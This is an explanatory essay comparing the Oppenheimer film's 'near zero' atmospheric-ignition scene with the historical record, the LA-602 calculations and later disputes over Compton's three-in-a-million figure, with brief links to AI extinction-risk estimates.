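# The "near zero" scene in Oppenheimer and the odds of extinction from AI

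## The scene and the historical record

*Oppenheimer* (2023) is a film by Christopher Nolan about J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. One of its best-known exchanges takes place in the hours before Trinity, the first test of an atomic bomb, on 16 July 1945. Oppenheimer is alone in a bunker with General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Groves has heard Enrico Fermi, one of the senior physicists, offering bets on "atmospheric ignition", the possibility that the heat of the bomb starts nuclear fusion in the air that spreads without limit. Groves asks whether pushing the button might destroy the world. Oppenheimer answers that nothing in three years of research supports the idea "except as the most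 remote possibility". When Groves asks how remote, Oppenheimer says the chances are "near zero" and asks what the general wants from theory alone. Groves replies, "Zero would be nice."

In discussions of AI, p(doom) means a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AI researchers were giving such estimates in public when the film opened in July 2023, and commentators soon put Groves's question to the people building AI.

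### How the film gets to "near zero"

*Gadget*, the final shooting script (Nolan, 21 April 2023), sets up the exchange some sixty pages earlier. Oppenheimer has gathered his physicists at Berkeley, and Edward Teller interrupts the opening summary to pass round a sheet of paper. The others turn pale as they read it. Hans Bethe, the theorist who later checks the result, calls it fantasy. Oppenheimer tells Bethe to do the calculation himself and takes Teller's paper to Albert Einstein in Princeton.

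Einstein reads it and concludes that the bomb "would ignite the atmosphere". He says Oppenheimer is lost in a quantum world of probabilities but needs certainty, and he declines to do the calculation. If the truth is catastrophic, he says, Oppenheimer must stop and share the finding with the Nazis so that neither side destroys the world.

Back at Berkeley, Bethe has good news. With narrower assumptions than Teller's, the chances of an uncontrolled reaction are "near zero". Oppenheimer repeats the phrase as a question and asks for more calculations. Bethe tells him that they would give the same answer, and that this is the best assurance he can get until somebody detonates a bomb. Oppenheimer doesn't much like the phrase, and neither does Groves when Oppenheimer uses it with him in July 1945. In that later scene, the stage direction has Oppenheimer smiling when he asks what Groves wants from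 theory.

Fermi's bet comes on the eve of the test. He goes round the base camp collecting guesses about the size of the explosion, then asks whether anyone wants "the side action on total atmospheric ignition". The scientists groan and laugh, while the soldiers look at one another. As Groves leaves for the base camp after the bunker scene, he asks Oppenheimer not to blow up the world.

Nolan returns to the idea in the last scene, which takes place after the war. Oppenheimer reminds Einstein of the calculations, and of the fear that the bomb would start a chain reaction and destroy the world. "I believe we did," he says, and pictures the growing nuclear arsenals. By then ignition has become a metaphor for the arms race, which is probably one reason Nolan gave it so much screen time.

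### What happened between 1942 and 1945

The real episode began in the summer of 1942, before Los Alamos existed. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who ran the wartime Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, had asked Oppenheimer to study whether a nuclear weapon was feasible, and Oppenheimer called a few theorists to Berkeley. *The Berkeley summer study* (Seidel, 1992) lists Bethe, Teller, John Van Vleck, Felix Bloch, Richard Tolman and Emil Konopinski. Bethe remembered about two months of meetings and a slightly different group, which included Oppenheimer's assistant Robert Serber and two younger Berkeley physicists. Serber and the students already understood the theory of the fission bomb well. Serber later recalled that everyone seemed to think this was settled and wanted to "talk about something interesting".

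Teller was interested in a much larger weapon, the "Super", later called the hydrogen bomb. A fission bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium. Teller wanted to use the heat from one to fuse nuclei of heavy hydrogen, which is roughly how the sun makes its energy. If a fission bomb could do this, it was natural to ask whether it could also fuse other light elements, such as the nitrogen that makes up most of the air.

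Bethe described the episode to the science journalist John Horgan in 1991, and Horgan printed the transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. One day Teller asked what would happen to the air if an atomic bomb went off in it. Two nitrogen nuclei can collide and become oxygen and carbon, which releases a lot of energy, and Teller asked whether the bomb could cause this. Oppenheimer "got quite excited" and went to tell Compton, his superior. Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". By his account, Teller was very quickly convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he got back.

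Compton was on holiday with his family at a lake in Michigan, and he drove Oppenheimer to the water so that they could talk in secret. The trip almost certainly took place in 1942. Bethe confirmed to Horgan that Teller raised the question that year, and in Bethe's account Oppenheimer left while the Berkeley group was still working on it. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, by Philip Ball, and Washington University's *Oppenheimer*, an article about Compton's part in the story, date the trip to July 1943, and Ball writes that Oppenheimer took the train from Los Alamos.

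According to Ball, the two men decided at the lake that they had to go on, since the Germans might be building a bomb too, and that they would meanwhile try to quantify the danger. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," Bethe said in a 1982 interview that Ball quotes, adding that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to make the trip.

At Los Alamos, Teller assigned the question to Konopinski, who worked with a colleague to analyze it in far more detail than Bethe had. Bethe called their calculations "much better" than his own and thought that they "put the question really at rest". The surviving statement of the argument is the report LA-602, from 1946, a year after Trinity. In March 1943, on the back of a letter from his trust officer, Oppenheimer jotted down a list of questions for the new laboratory, which Carr (2021) reproduces in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*. One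 is about the chances of starting thermonuclear reactions and includes the words "What would this do?" The items around it are about development problems and the time required, so he was more likely thinking of the Super than of igniting the atmosphere.

Fermi really did offer the bet. Bethe, Groves and the Los Alamos historian Carr all report it, and all three treat it as a joke or something close to one. Bethe said that Fermi did not believe in the danger and wanted to relieve the tension; he thought that maybe a few people took the bet. Groves described the terms more exactly, in a recollection that Slashdot reprinted from Garrett Graff's oral history of the bomb. Fermi offered wagers on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if it did, whether it would "merely destroy New Mexico or destroy the world". Groves was annoyed at the time, but later wrote that the talk had helped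 to "smooth down the frayed nerves" at the base camp.

The scientists also ran a separate betting pool, at a dollar each, on the size of the explosion. Science Musings (1992), drawing on Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, gives some of the entries: 45,000 tons of TNT for Teller, 8,000 for Bethe and 300 for Oppenheimer. In Nolan's film, Oppenheimer bets 3,000 tons. The official figure today is 21,000 tons. The bets are a fair guide to what the physicists were unsure of that night. They could not predict the size of the explosion to within a factor of a hundred, and several feared a dud. Bethe told Horgan that his one worry at Trinity was the initiator, a component he had helped to design, and that it never occurred to him that the test would set the atmosphere on fire.

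Bethe was the best-placed witness, but he was speaking almost half a century later, after many years of rejecting the story. In a comment that appears in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (Horgan, 2023), Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, says he suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by 1991 and was "probably" playing down both the effort that went into it and the concern that remained in 1945. He cites Daniel Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*, which argues that the scientists worried more than they later admitted. Wellerstein does not accept Ellsberg's whole case, but he thinks it shows that the idea was harder to dismiss as nonsense at the time than Bethe claimed. Seidel, a historian who is no alarmist, likewise says that Teller had raised a worry "not entirely extinguished until the Trinity test".

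Some contemporary evidence supports Wellerstein. In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that a Super could not possibly ignite the atmosphere, and that in his opinion the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the Super at the time and had a motive to make it look safe by comparison, so his remark should carry less weight. Still, he had raised the problem himself and helped to resolve it, and he was writing three months after the test. James Conant, a chemist who helped to oversee the project from Washington, recorded that the flash at Trinity lasted longer than he expected. For an instant he thought that the reaction in the atmosphere, which people around him had been joking about a few minutes earlier, had begun.

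The physicists who had done the calculations did not expect the bomb to destroy the planet. Doubt lasted longest among people who had not seen the calculations. Bethe said the matter was never at rest in Compton's mind because Compton had not seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's.

### Where the film departs from the record

Einstein did not belong to the Manhattan Project, and Wellerstein notes that nobody consulted him on anything in that phase of it. Nolan knowingly replaced Compton with Einstein because, as he told *The New York Times* in a remark that Washington University quotes, "Einstein is the personality people know." The choice is reasonable for a film and gives Nolan his ending, but it changes the kind of meeting that took place. The real Oppenheimer took the problem to Compton, his superior, who had authority over the work and, if the novelist Pearl Buck reported him correctly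 in 1959, a definite limit on the risk he would accept. In the film, Oppenheimer takes it to a famous outsider who can only offer advice. Nothing like Einstein's suggestion about warning the Nazis appears in what Bethe told Horgan or in what Ball reports of Compton's account.

The closing scene suits Compton rather well. In a speech at the National Book Awards in March 1959, he compared the arms race to a chemical reaction in which each stage releases more energy than the one before, until the fuel runs out or the container bursts. The Washington University article places this passage alongside the last lines Nolan wrote for Oppenheimer, which closely resemble it.

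Nolan also changed when the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", comes up. Wellerstein points out that at Berkeley the question of igniting the atmosphere arose after Teller had presented the Super, which is the natural order. In the film, Teller raises ignition at the first meeting and proposes the Super only later, at Los Alamos. Wellerstein guesses that Nolan wanted to avoid confusing people. With this change, the film introduces the fear without any background, and Nolan then has to explain it without fusion.

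Oppenheimer's explanation of the danger in the film is wrong. In the script he tells Einstein that a neutron smashes into a nucleus and releases more neutrons, which smash into other nuclei, and that in Teller's calculation "the chain reaction doesn't stop". He says much the same to Groves in the bunker. This describes fission in uranium or plutonium, which cannot spread beyond the bomb's own fuel because nitrogen and oxygen nuclei do not split and release the neutrons needed to sustain it. In Teller's scenario, the fission bomb would ignite fusion in the air, and each patch of hot nitrogen would release enough energy to heat the next. The difference matters for the comparison with AI because the two versions leave different things unknown. Nolan's physicists cannot say why a runaway process would ever end, whereas the real ones had to compare heat gained with heat lost, which they could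 do by hand, using pessimistic assumptions wherever they lacked measurements.

Critics of the film usually contrast its "near zero" with a line that Bethe wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in the 1970s: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Smith does so too in *Scientists Debunk the Scariest Scene in Oppenheimer*. He suspects that the film's phrase goes back to the odds that Buck reported from Compton, and he may be right. But Nolan's phrase is close to right for 1942. Bethe described his first result to Horgan as "incredibly unlikely", which seems to mean much the same as "near zero", and used "impossible" for what Konopinski showed later.

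The film's real distortion is to leave out the theoretical work that followed. Bethe tells Oppenheimer that more calculation would only give the same answer, and three years later Oppenheimer gives Groves that answer, "near zero". In reality, Konopinski did the work that Bethe considered decisive during those years. A viewer comes away thinking that theory had reached its limit in 1942 and that only the explosion could settle the rest. Oppenheimer says in the bunker that in an hour and fifty-eight minutes "we'll know". That was true of the size of the explosion, which was the reason for holding a test, but it was true of ignition only in the sense that any experiment confirms what the experimenters already believe. Wellerstein, who is kinder about this than most, thinks the film does "an OK job" of making clear that the scientists did not expect ignition, and that a layman like Groves might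 well have found their talk of probabilities unnerving.

Nolan appears to have invented the conversation in the bunker. Bethe does not mention it in the interview with Horgan. In the passages that Carr and Graff quote, Groves recalls the wagers, his irritation and his change of mind, but does not mention taking Oppenheimer aside to ask about the end of the world. In Carr's account, both men were preoccupied with the weather that night, because rain would have brought the fallout down in concentrated form and President Truman was waiting at Potsdam for news.

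Groves was asked about the risk at the 1945 Senate hearings on atomic energy, and his answer, reprinted in Ptak (2019), is very different from that of Matt Damon's character, who balks at anything above zero. Senator Richard Russell of Georgia had read in the papers that some scientists thought a large number of bombs might turn the earth into a new star. Groves replied that he did not worry about it, because "if it happens it will be all over". He added that what mattered was whether anyone could build a single bomb big enough, not how many bombs there were, and that no one knew what size that was. He claimed no knowledge of his own, but said the best advisers had told him that they were "not a bit worried". He expected the question to outlast him and was content to leave the worry to the next generation. Someone had therefore briefed him, either before or after Trinity, and he seems to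 have found the briefing sufficient.

### Nolan on the scene

In an August 2023 interview, which NPR repeated the following winter as Fresh Air's *Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world*, Terry Gross played the bunker exchange and asked Nolan what it had been like to think about it while making the film. He answered that the leading scientists "could not completely eliminate the possibility of this chain reaction", and that this was one of the things that drew him to Oppenheimer. He called it the most dramatic situation he could conceive of and said, "It beats anything in fiction." He had already used it in the dialogue of his previous film, *Tenet*, as an analogy for that film's science-fiction threat. Afterwards Robert Pattinson, one of the actors in *Tenet*, gave him a book of Oppenheimer's post-war speeches. With *Oppenheimer*, Nolan wanted to take the audience into the room where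 the scientists would push the button.

AI does not come up in the repeat broadcast. Nolan makes a claim about physics, then repeats it with the qualification that the scientists could not rule out global destruction "using theory alone". Gross had been more cautious in her question, saying that the scientists were really convinced there would be no ignition, but that one never quite knows from theory what will happen when a bomb goes off. Bethe would have disagreed with both of them. When Horgan suggested that standing at Trinity without a worry was a great test of one's belief, Bethe laughed and finished the sentence with "In science."

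## What the LA-602 report calculated

Bethe's confidence rested on comparing how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy by radiating it away. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller worked through that comparison in detail in LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which they finished in August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. Some press accounts wrongly date the report before the test. HotAir's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019) puts it six months before, which would make it the document that cleared the bomb for firing.

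Before Trinity, the scientists had Bethe's calculations from 1942 and Konopinski's from Los Alamos. Bethe told Horgan that Konopinski's filled "one or two very good papers". Konopinski and Teller also seem to have written an unpublished report in 1943, though only a reference to it has turned up. LA-602 probably follows the same reasoning, but it is unclear how much of its detail existed by July 1945.

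Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, may have prompted the 1946 version. That March, before Pacific tests that were to include an underwater explosion, he wrote to Bethe to warn that a bomb might start fusion in the water. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. He mostly feared a public backlash against science if the argument for safety turned out to be flimsy. His letter reached Groves, and the timing fits, but the link to LA-602 is a guess.

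### What it would take for air to burn

A nitrogen nucleus contains seven positively charged protons, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other strongly. In ordinary air they never get close enough to react. But in a hot enough gas, the atoms lose their electrons and the bare nuclei collide at great speed. Some collide hard enough to overcome the repulsion, and a few others get through by quantum tunnelling, which lets a particle cross a barrier that it lacks the energy to get over. Once two nuclei touch, the nuclear force can rearrange their protons and neutrons into more tightly bound nuclei. The products carry off the released energy and heat the gas by hitting other nuclei.

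The loose electrons counteract this. Nuclei lose some of their energy to electrons in collisions, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off radiation, mostly X-rays at these temperatures. Physicists call this bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is nearly transparent to it, so the energy escapes the hot region.

Fusion can spread only if each new region of air gains more energy than it loses. A very hot bomb may fuse some nitrogen nearby, but the reaction dies out if the air loses energy faster than it gains it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller defined the safety factor as the rate of energy loss divided by the rate of gain, so the air cools when the factor is above 1.

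LA-602 considered whether a big enough fireball could trap its own radiation, as stars do, and rejected the possibility because hot radiation holds an enormous amount of energy. In the sun, radiation takes millions of years to escape, and nuclei, electrons and radiation all reach the same temperature (Wiescher and Langanke 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Rough arithmetic supports the report's conclusion. Fusing all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air would release about 3.5 × 10²⁰ MeV. (An MeV is a million electron-volts; burning a fuel chemically releases a few electron-volts per atom.) Filling the same volume with radiation at a temperature of 1 MeV, or about 12 billion degrees, would take about 200 billion times as much energy.

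### Assuming the worst

Many of the quantities were uncertain in 1946, and LA-602 deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever there was doubt. It concentrated on nitrogen because oxygen, the other main component of air, has a much more stable nucleus. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can produce several different pairs of fragments. LA-602 assumed that every reaction releases 17.7 MeV, the yield when the products are a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). The two nuclei can also merge into one, which releases more energy, but this happens rarely and the energy escapes as gamma rays.

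They also needed the cross section, which measures how likely two nuclei are to react when they meet. Physicists express it as an area in barns, where one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. Nobody had measured it for two nitrogen nuclei, so the authors used 2 barns, roughly the area the nuclei present to each other. This amounts to assuming that every pair that touches reacts. They ran the calculation once with 2 barns at every energy, as if the nuclei did not repel each other electrically, and once with a cross section that fell at low energies according to George Gamow's formula for tunnelling.

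The energy gained per second by each nitrogen nucleus is then

gain = ½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, v is the speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in the hot gas. The half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV the nuclei approach each other at about 6% of the speed of light, and the formula gives a gain of roughly 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

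Calculating the radiation loss takes an extra step because the loss depends on the temperature of the electrons, which is much lower than that of the nuclei. Electrons heat up until they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it. LA-602 solves for the temperature at which the two rates match and uses it to calculate the loss.

At low temperatures the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains, because hardly any nuclei overcome their repulsion. The safety factor shrinks quickly as the air gets hotter, because more nuclei react and the electrons do not radiate enough to compensate. Hotter electrons take up energy less readily, so their temperature falls further behind that of the nuclei. The factor reaches its minimum, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV, where each nucleus would gain about 1.3 million MeV per second and lose about 2.1 million. LA-602 calls this minimum the "only disquieting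 feature" of its result, as quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

A safety margin of 1.6 is small when the risk is the end of the world, but it applies at 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a nuclear explosion heats the air to a few million degrees.

### How big a bomb?

Heating a small pocket of air to 10 MeV would not be enough for fusion to spread. Alpha particles carry most of the energy from fusion, and at such temperatures one would travel about 57 metres before transferring its energy to other nuclei. In a much smaller fireball, the particles would escape into the cold air outside. LA-602 therefore calculates how much bomb material it would take to heat a sphere of air 57 metres in radius to that temperature.

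Such a sphere has a volume of about 776,000 cubic metres and contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. At a temperature of 10 MeV, the average nucleus has one and a half times that energy, or 15 MeV, so the nuclei need a total of 6 × 10³² MeV. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium or plutonium yields about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so heating the sphere's nuclei takes 1.2 million kilograms of fuel. The bomb has to heat the electrons too, which brings the total to around 1.5 million kilograms, or 1,500 tonnes.

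This figure is for a perfect bomb that puts all its energy into heating that one sphere. LA-602 estimates that at most 1% would go there, which raises the requirement to 150,000 tonnes. Only about one kilogram of plutonium split at Trinity, so the first atomic bomb fell short by a factor of about a hundred million. A 150,000-tonne lump of uranium would fill nearly 8,000 cubic metres, which is consistent with the report's abstract, where the required bombs are put at more than 1,000 cubic metres.

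Two complications reduce the safety margin in this estimate. A hydrogen bomb burning deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, loses less of its energy as radiation, so a larger share might heat the air. Nitrogen can also fuse into carbon and oxygen, the reaction that Bethe described to Horgan. These heavier fragments travel only about 7 metres, and a sphere of that radius has about one five-hundredth of the volume. By the same arithmetic, a fission bomb would have to burn about 280 tonnes at 1% efficiency, which is still wildly unrealistic for 1945, but much less so. However, the carbon-oxygen reaction releases less energy, so its safety factor starts higher.

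LA-602 gives another argument for very large bombs. In a large enough ball of hot air, X-rays hit electrons on their way out and, on average, gain energy from them. Physicists call this inverse Compton scattering, after Arthur Compton, whom Oppenheimer visited at the lake. It cools the electrons further, and the effect gets stronger as the fireball grows. Even if a reaction somehow started, it would have to survive this loss after spreading no more than a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

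The authors also considered a bomb exploding over the sea, which could throw up clouds of water vapour. Hydrogen nuclei from the water might react with nitrogen, but they concluded that this would add little to the gains they had already assumed. They knew of other effects that would have kept some of the bomb's energy from feeding a reaction, but left these out because their policy was to assume the worst.

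### "Likely" and "impossible"

People who quote LA-602 can come away with quite different impressions because its abstract makes two different claims. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints most of the abstract, which starts with the claim that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started" and ends with the claim that one is "impossible". The first claim is based on the balance of energy gains and losses at any temperature whatever, where the margin might be as low as 1.6 and one of the inputs was an educated guess. The authors wrote "impossible" only after adding the size of the bomb and the Compton losses.

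The last page of LA-602 is more cautious than the abstract. It leaves open a "distant possibility" that "some other less simple mode of burning" could keep itself going. It also warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. The report concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" nitrogen fusion to spread, and that unlimited spread is even less likely. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

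Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, quotes these caveats in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) but still thinks LA-602 "fairly definitively refuted" the danger. He reports that he asked Bethe about it through an intermediary in 2000, and that Bethe still considered the analysis definitive. Kent found that LA-602 contains no estimate of the probability of ignition and nothing from which a reader could derive one. The safety factor is a ratio of energies, so a value of 1.6 does not give the odds of ignition.

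It seems almost certain that Trinity could not have ignited the atmosphere, as the settled reading holds. The doubts remaining in LA-602 were mostly about what would happen in a large mass of air already at billions of degrees, which Trinity could not produce. The estimate of the bomb size needed does not depend on the nitrogen cross section, so a bad guess at the cross section would not have made Trinity dangerous. The request for more work makes better sense as advice about future bombs, since Teller wanted ones a thousand times more powerful. Physicists also normally make such requests when they have had to guess an important number. LA-602 does not show whether Oppenheimer had an equally complete argument in July 1945.

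### The number nobody had measured

The most serious objection to the calculation is that it used a guessed cross section, which more careful arithmetic could not have fixed. The nuclear astrophysicists Wiescher and Langanke write that there were no experimental data on the relevant fusion reactions before Trinity, and that ignition therefore "could not be deemed impossible".

LA-602 assumed a cross section so high that the true value was very unlikely to exceed it. The nuclear force acts only over tiny distances, so nuclei that miss each other do not fuse, and many that touch bounce apart. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so the true value would have to be about 3.2 barns to bring the safety factor down from 1.6 to 1, at the most dangerous temperature and before counting the Compton losses. The authors also had measurements from experiments that fired neutrons and alpha particles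 at nitrogen, where the peak cross sections were only about an eighth of a barn. These reactions differ from nitrogen fusion, so the comparison is at best suggestive evidence that the assumed value was high enough.

The measurement came several years later. After President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop the hydrogen bomb, scientists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee set out to test nitrogen directly. According to a history published by Y-12, the Oak Ridge weapons plant, the young physicist Alexander Zucker first built a source of nitrogen atoms with three electrons stripped off. In the spring of 1951 he began work on a 63-inch cyclotron, a machine that accelerates charged particles in a spiral, to fire these atoms. The cyclotron took about nine months to install and fitted inside the magnets of equipment that had separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. Zucker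 and his colleague Harry Reynolds then measured the cross section and found it too small for ignition to be a credible threat.

The accounts differ on how much Zucker knew. In the Y-12 version, his task was to find out whether a hydrogen bomb could ignite the air, while Wiescher and Langanke cite his recollection that nobody directly told the experimenters why the data mattered. Both accounts agree that the measured fusion probability was lower than the value assumed in LA-602. The assumption was therefore pessimistic, as intended, but for more than six years after Trinity that was a judgment no measurement had confirmed.

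### Later calculations

Wiescher and Langanke write that some concern lasted throughout the testing programme, because each increase in explosive power reduced the estimated margin. The question came up again with underwater tests, since water is far denser than air and contains more hydrogen. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded the 50-megaton Tsar Bomba, well over two thousand times as powerful as Trinity, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

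In 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, revived the argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warning that a bomb might ignite the air and the oceans. Bethe was replying to Dudley when he called this "simply impossible." The Department of Energy also asked Roger Batzel, director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, to look at the risk again. In a classified letter quoted by Inside Science, Batzel answered that "extremely conservative calculations" ruled out a self-sustaining reaction in air or sea, even with unrealistically powerful bombs.

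A few years later, the Livermore physicists Weaver and Wood (1979) published a full treatment, *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. They worked out what a planet would need for a nuclear detonation to travel through its air or water indefinitely. They treated both radiation about as hot as the gas and gas much hotter than the radiation, which covers the trapped radiation that LA-602 had dealt with briefly. Wood was a protégé of Teller's, so the two were not complete outsiders, but they published in *Physical Review A*, where any physicist could check the argument.

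They concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a detonation under any circumstances. They found that an ocean with about twenty times as much deuterium as real seawater could, but only if it were set off by a bomb of 20 million megatons, equal to 400,000 Tsar Bombas.

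## The three-in-a-million figure and acceptable risk

The three-in-a-million figure comes from "The bomb – the end of the world?", a March 1959 article by Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton about Oppenheimer's wartime visit. In a passage that Inside Science reprints, she wrote that Compton would not have gone ahead if the chances of vaporizing the earth had come out above "approximately three in one million". "Calculation proved the figures slightly less," she added, and the project continued. LA-602 contains no odds of igniting the atmosphere, and the most exact figure in the film's script is "near zero".

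Buck reported both a limit that Compton set and a probability that somebody calculated. The evidence that Compton set the limit is much better than the evidence that anybody calculated the probability.

### Did Compton say it?

Almost certainly nobody calculated such a probability, and Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Buck's figure. The claim that the answer was only "slightly" below the limit is also suspicious, because the physicists would have needed to tell 2.9 in a million from 3.1 when they could not agree on even the rough size of the explosion.

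The limit is harder to dismiss, because Compton never disputed the article even though it portrayed him as gambling with everyone's life. Kent infers from this that Compton probably did say what Buck reported. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* adds that Compton lived for another three years and was still lecturing in the month before he died. But his silence is weak evidence, because Kent also notes that the article caused no controversy, so nobody was pressing Compton for a correction.

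Philip Ball, in *Nautilus*, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, almost word for word. This casts more doubt on her dialogue than on the views in it, which were Compton's either way. But the sentence with the three-in-a-million figure is her paraphrase, so any error in it could be hers.

In the 1970s Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In his 2000 reply to Kent, he instead suggested that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". The later explanation, which accepts that Compton gave the number, seems more likely. Compton was looking back after some seventeen years, and he probably put a number on the risk he would have tolerated, with the matching calculation added in the telling. Buck also attributes to him the remark that it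 would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Taken literally, this rules out accepting any risk, so it fits badly even with a limit of three in a million.

### How the number changed

Horace Dudley revived the figure in his 1975 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He gave it as "a probability of slightly less than three parts in a million", which sounds like the result of a calculation rather than a limit Compton had set.

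Bethe rejected the figure in that form in 1976, writing that there had never been any such probability because ignition was impossible. He shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war but thought there were enough good reasons to oppose it without adding a false one. Dudley accepted some of the criticism and raised new possibilities, including hydrogen fusion in the sea. The *Bulletin*'s editor answered the point about fusion himself and closed the correspondence, joking that another reply from Bethe might start "a chain reaction which we could probably not contain".

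Later writers misstated the number. In a note to his published interview with Bethe, Horgan gives Compton's odds as "slightly less" than one in three million, and he repeats this in his 2023 article on the film. Three in a million is one in 333,333, so the error makes the risk look nine times smaller. The *Guardian*'s 2025 story *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* makes the same error in nearly the same words as Horgan's note, which was probably its source. A 2025 blog post, *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI*, copied it from the *Guardian*.

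The *Guardian* was reporting on *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), in which the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT name a measure of AI risk after Compton. They call the story apocryphal and put his estimate at less than 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty in a million. That limit is ninety times the figure in the *Guardian*.

### Four meanings of "near zero"

Oppenheimer's "near zero" in the film could mean any of four things. It could be a loose way of saying that the bomb cannot physically ignite the atmosphere. It could be a calculated probability, as when an engineer works out how often a system will fail from how often its valves stick. It could be an upper bound, meaning that the risk is no higher than some figure and may well be zero. Or it could be a degree of belief, meaning the odds at which an informed person would bet given the evidence so far.

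Kent shows how easily people confuse a bound with an estimate. In 1999 physicists considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in New York State, could create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. A group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, reasoned that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space. If these made dangerous strangelets, stars would be exploding more often than astronomers observe. The group concluded that ten years of running the collider carried a risk of less than one in 50 million. This is an upper bound, and the true risk could be exactly zero. Kent advises anyone relying on a bound alone to ask whether they would still go ahead if they knew the risk was as high as the bound allows.

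Bethe was right that ignition was physically impossible and that nobody had calculated a probability. Ignition does not happen at random, so a million repetitions of Trinity would never have ignited the atmosphere. But a reader of Dudley's article might reasonably have wanted to know how sure anyone could have been on the morning of the test, and "not a matter of probabilities" does not answer that. Odds can express how sure someone is even when the answer is fixed, as when guessing whether a large number is prime before checking.

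Bethe's wording grew more certain over time. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported. In the *Bulletin*, Bethe (1946) called public concern about the air and the sea "of course, very well taken" and said it was necessary to examine the matter in great detail. In 1976 he called ignition "simply impossible", and by 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense". Some of this change is probably manners, since a person is more likely to hedge before senators than after decades of answering the same question. But Bethe also had better evidence by 1976, including the measurements of nitrogen fusion, so he could reasonably be more confident even though the physics had not changed.

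### When the calculation itself is wrong

A person who reads a proof that something is impossible still has to decide how far to trust the proof. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this model error with a standard formula from probability theory. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

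where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. A safety report can give only P(X | A), because its authors cannot fully allow for their own undetected mistakes.

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, one chance in a thousand that the catastrophe happens. Multiplying these gives a one-in-a-million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. The case where the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion. The reader's total estimate is therefore about a thousand times the published one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

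When a report concludes that something is impossible, P(X | A) is zero and only the second half of the formula is left. With the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, Compton's three in a million would be the right degree of belief if the chance of ignition given a flaw were 0.3%. The figure therefore makes some sense as a degree of belief, but not as the result of a calculation. It still looks too high for Trinity if the physicists already knew that the bomb was far too small to heat enough air.

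Ord and colleagues base their one-in-a-thousand figure partly on retractions. One statistical model suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the scrutiny that the top ones do. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug perhaps 1 or 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Neither figure comes from physics, where errors may be rarer, and a retraction rate misses flaws that nobody notices.

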